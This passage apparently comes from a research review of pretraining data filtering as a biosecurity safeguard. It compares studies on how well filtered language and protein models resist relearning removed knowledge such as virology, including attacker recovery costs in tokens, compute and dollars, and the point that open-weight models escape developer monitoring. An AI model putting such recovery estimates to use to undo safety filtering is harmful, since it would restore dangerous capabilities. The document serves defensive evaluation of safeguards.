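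Roland and colleagues measured the gap between filtered and unfiltered models with a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model of the same size had completed when it reached the filtered model's loss. As models grew, the ratio fell on the removed subjects but stayed about the same on general text and virology. GRAM's results were close to those of the filtered models at each size. These ratios can't be compared with a slowdown of 7,000, because each comes from one model's progress during training, not from a series of models of different sizes.

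They suggest that the trend arises because a very small model improves at predicting nuclear physics mostly by learning ordinary English, which it can pick up from any text. Once a larger model has learned English, more of its further improvement has to come from learning physics itself, and a filtered model misses that improvement. Marosi and Antal's account of corpus support, in which a skill's own examples matter more as a model progresses, also predicts this trend.

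The larger filtered models also recovered less of the missing ability when the researchers trained them on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. But this amount stayed the same at every model size, while the unfiltered models used for comparison were trained on more text as size increased. At 20 tokens per parameter, half a million tokens is about a fifth of the text on each subject used to train the unfiltered 50-million-parameter model, but only about 0.2% of that used to train the 5-billion-parameter model. Some of the apparent gain in resistance therefore comes from the design of the test, because the larger models had more to catch up on with the same amount of text.

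These runs also assumed that every document had a correct label. At 800 million parameters, Roland and colleagues left half the training data unlabelled and treated it as general text. The filtered models then did as well on the removed subjects as the unfiltered model had 85% of the way through training. With GRAM the figure was 60%, because much of what the model learned from unlabelled text ended up in modules that the researchers could switch off. They tested this at only one size, so it is not clear whether the gap would still have widened as models grew with so many labels missing. In the fully labelled experiments, they also did only one run each at 2 and 5 billion parameters.

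In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, a reader asked whether GRAM and filtering would remain useful once models could work out any missing knowledge for themselves. A respondent argued that they would, because a developer could monitor the material a user supplied and step in before the model reached a dangerous answer. The user would also need a lot of compute to have the model work through millions of tokens of virology first. The respondent conceded that models may eventually regain the ability, so the argument depends on recovery being compute-intensive and visible to the developer. Developers can't monitor open-weight models that users run themselves, so only the compute requirement would remain for those models.

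### How much protein models learn from adjacent data

Maiwald and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions tested whether the trend holds outside language. They trained models of five sizes, each on 315 billion tokens. One filter removed every protein that a database listed as viral. A stricter one also removed about 1.9 million other proteins that closely resembled them.

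The table shows the ordinary filter's effect on loss and on predictions of how mutations change viral proteins, then the stricter filter's additional effect. The prediction score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks mutations exactly as laboratory experiments do and about 0 if its ranking is unrelated to theirs.

| Parameters | Rise in viral loss (nats) | Change in viral prediction score | Further rise in loss with the stricter filter (nats) |
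|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | 0.0005 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0.0007 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | 0.086 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the viral prediction score rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered models, or 36% as much. The filtered models had no proteins labelled as viral to learn from, so the 36% measures transfer, the share of the improvement that larger models could get from adjacent data. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%.

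The last column suggests that larger models learn more from closely related data. Removing the similar proteins made almost no difference to the smallest model but increased the largest model's gap by half. The similar proteins may include some residue, since retroviruses insert their genes into the DNA of the animals they infect, and a database may list the resulting proteins under the animal. In either case, a filter that is good enough for a small model may leave in data from which a larger model can learn much more.

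The effect of filtering also varied widely between virus families. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the rise in the 3-billion-parameter model's viral loss, counting only families with enough test proteins to judge. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had worsened predictions of mutation effects. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, so there was more ability for filtering to remove. A developer worried about a different family could not tell from the average whether filtering affected it.

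More training on the same data also widened the gap. At 650 million parameters, the stricter filter's effect on viral loss grew from 0.058 nats early in training to 0.147 at the end. The researchers copied the design of the original ESM-2 models but trained theirs for fewer steps, and they expect that longer training would have made the effect larger.

### Recovery costs in tokens, compute and dollars

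Recovery can be cheap even when the gap is wider. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the strictly filtered 3-billion-parameter model on viral proteins again, it matched the unfiltered model after $47 to $79 of rented computing time. At the same prices, pretraining it would have cost about $19,000. Recovery took much less computation in the smaller models. At 650 million parameters, even the measure that needed the most computation took 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, compared with 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion.

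These figures leave out the cost of finding and preparing the data. That cost is low for proteins because most of the sequences are public, but it could be much higher for a subject whose key documents are hard to obtain. The filtered language models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted fine-tuning runs of about 300 million tokens. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost about $50, so an attacker with a suitable dataset could afford to train for much longer.

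Researchers disagree about whether larger filtered models need relatively more or less training to recover what was filtered out. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining budget to catch up with an unfiltered model. The share fell even faster for models treated with the unlearning method RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing RMU took one-thirteenth as many tokens as undoing the blanking out of medical tokens during pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in protein models, where larger models needed a greater share of their pretraining tokens to recover.

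Much of this conflict comes from how the researchers set their training budgets. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, so the same number of recovery tokens made up a smaller share of the total. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model 315 billion tokens, so the share could fall only if the number of recovery tokens fell.

The medical recovery tests in Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER* show how much the choice of unit matters. *DETER* tests filtering alone and filtering with suppression, which adjusts the model every 50 training steps to make it worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The shares in the table assume 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, about the ratio used in the paper.

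| Parameters | Filter alone: tokens to recover | Share of pretraining | Filter and suppression: tokens to recover | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 0.0058% | 390,000 | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 0.0027% | 470,000 | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 0.0012% | 1,580,000 | 0.015% |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 0.0005% | 2,090,000 | 0.010% |

With the filter alone, the number of tokens needed for recovery fell by about a quarter from the smallest model to the largest, and the share of pretraining fell twelvefold. The compute needed still rose about sevenfold, because each token takes more operations in a larger model. Recovery therefore became slightly easier measured by tokens, much easier measured by share of pretraining, and much harder measured by compute. The number of tokens matters to an attacker who has trouble finding suitable text, and compute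 matters to one who has plenty. The share of pretraining matters to neither, though it is useful for comparing models of different sizes.

The protein results look less unusual in these terms. Recovery on the slowest group of viral proteins took about 0.3 to 0.4 billion tokens at 150 million parameters, 0.9 to 1.0 billion at 650 million, and 0.8 to 1.3 billion at 3 billion. The number clearly rose between the first two sizes but may not have risen after that. The largest model had 20 times as many parameters as the 150-million-parameter one and needed two to five times as many tokens. If its pretraining budget had also been 20 times as large, the share of that budget needed for recovery would probably have fallen, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments. This isn't certain, because a longer pretraining run would also have widened the gap that fine-tuning had to close.

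Training budgets don't explain why the number of tokens needed to undo filtering rose for proteins but not for the document-filtered language models, but the thoroughness of the filter might. A document filter leaves many scraps of medical text in the training data, and a larger model may already have learned enough from them to catch up quickly. The token filter in *DETER* left less behind, and the number of tokens needed to undo it rose from 160,000 for the smallest model to 230,000 for the largest. Part of that rise may come from Glarou and Jaggi removing 20% of tokens at the largest size and 15% at the others. General English may also prepare a model for medicine better than non-viral proteins prepare one for viruses.

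### What suppression adds

At 1.03 billion parameters, the model with suppression needed over 20 times as many medical tokens to recover medical knowledge as the model with filtering alone, compared with only three times as many at 113 million. Its general loss was close to that of an unfiltered model at both sizes, so suppression seems to give more protection as models grow, with little harm to general performance. An unlearning method that the researchers applied after pretraining, using the same number of medical tokens, never increased the number of tokens needed for recovery by more than half.

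Suppression's advantage is narrower than the factor of 20 implies. That figure refers to loss on medical papers. On medical exam questions, the token-filtered models matched the suppressed ones by the end of the same fine-tuning. Suppression also uses extra compute and made the models somewhat worse at biology. Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting at the largest size and pretrained each model only once, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain.

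Even with suppression, 2.09 million tokens is only about the length of a few hundred scientific papers. An attacker who has the papers could train a model of this size on them for very little money. Suppression would matter more if the number of tokens kept rising with model size, or if the filtered subject had only a small literature.

### How far the experiments are from the largest models

Training a leading commercial model takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The table compares that amount with the training compute of the largest model in each study, estimated at six operations per parameter for each token.

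| Study | Largest model | Training operations | How many times more 10²⁵ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DETER* | 1.03 billion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 80,000 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | 25,000 |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | 3,300 |
| Maiwald and colleagues (proteins) | 3 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 1,800 |

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models of only one size, using about 2 × 10²² operations for each, so their results can't show a trend with scale. Roland and colleagues trained language models across a range of about 10,000-fold in training compute. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take about 3,300 times the compute of their largest model, which on a logarithmic scale is nearly as large a step as the whole range they tested.

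Developers also train the largest models to reason at length and to use search tools, and Roland and colleagues say they don't know how such later training would affect the separation between removed and retained subjects. Models that can look things up or work through a problem in writing have ways to make up for missing knowledge, and the models in these experiments mostly lacked those abilities.

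The cost of recovery is uncertain when extrapolated to 10²⁵ operations of pretraining compute. The largest protein model needed 0.24% to 0.42% of its pretraining compute to recover. If the same share applied, recovery would cost roughly $80,000 to $140,000 at the prices Maiwald and colleagues used. At the 0.0005% that the largest document-filtered model in *DETER* needed, it would cost about $160, or less if the share kept falling. With suppression, it would cost around $3,300. These estimates are for matching an unfiltered model of the same size, so an attacker with a more modest aim might pay less.
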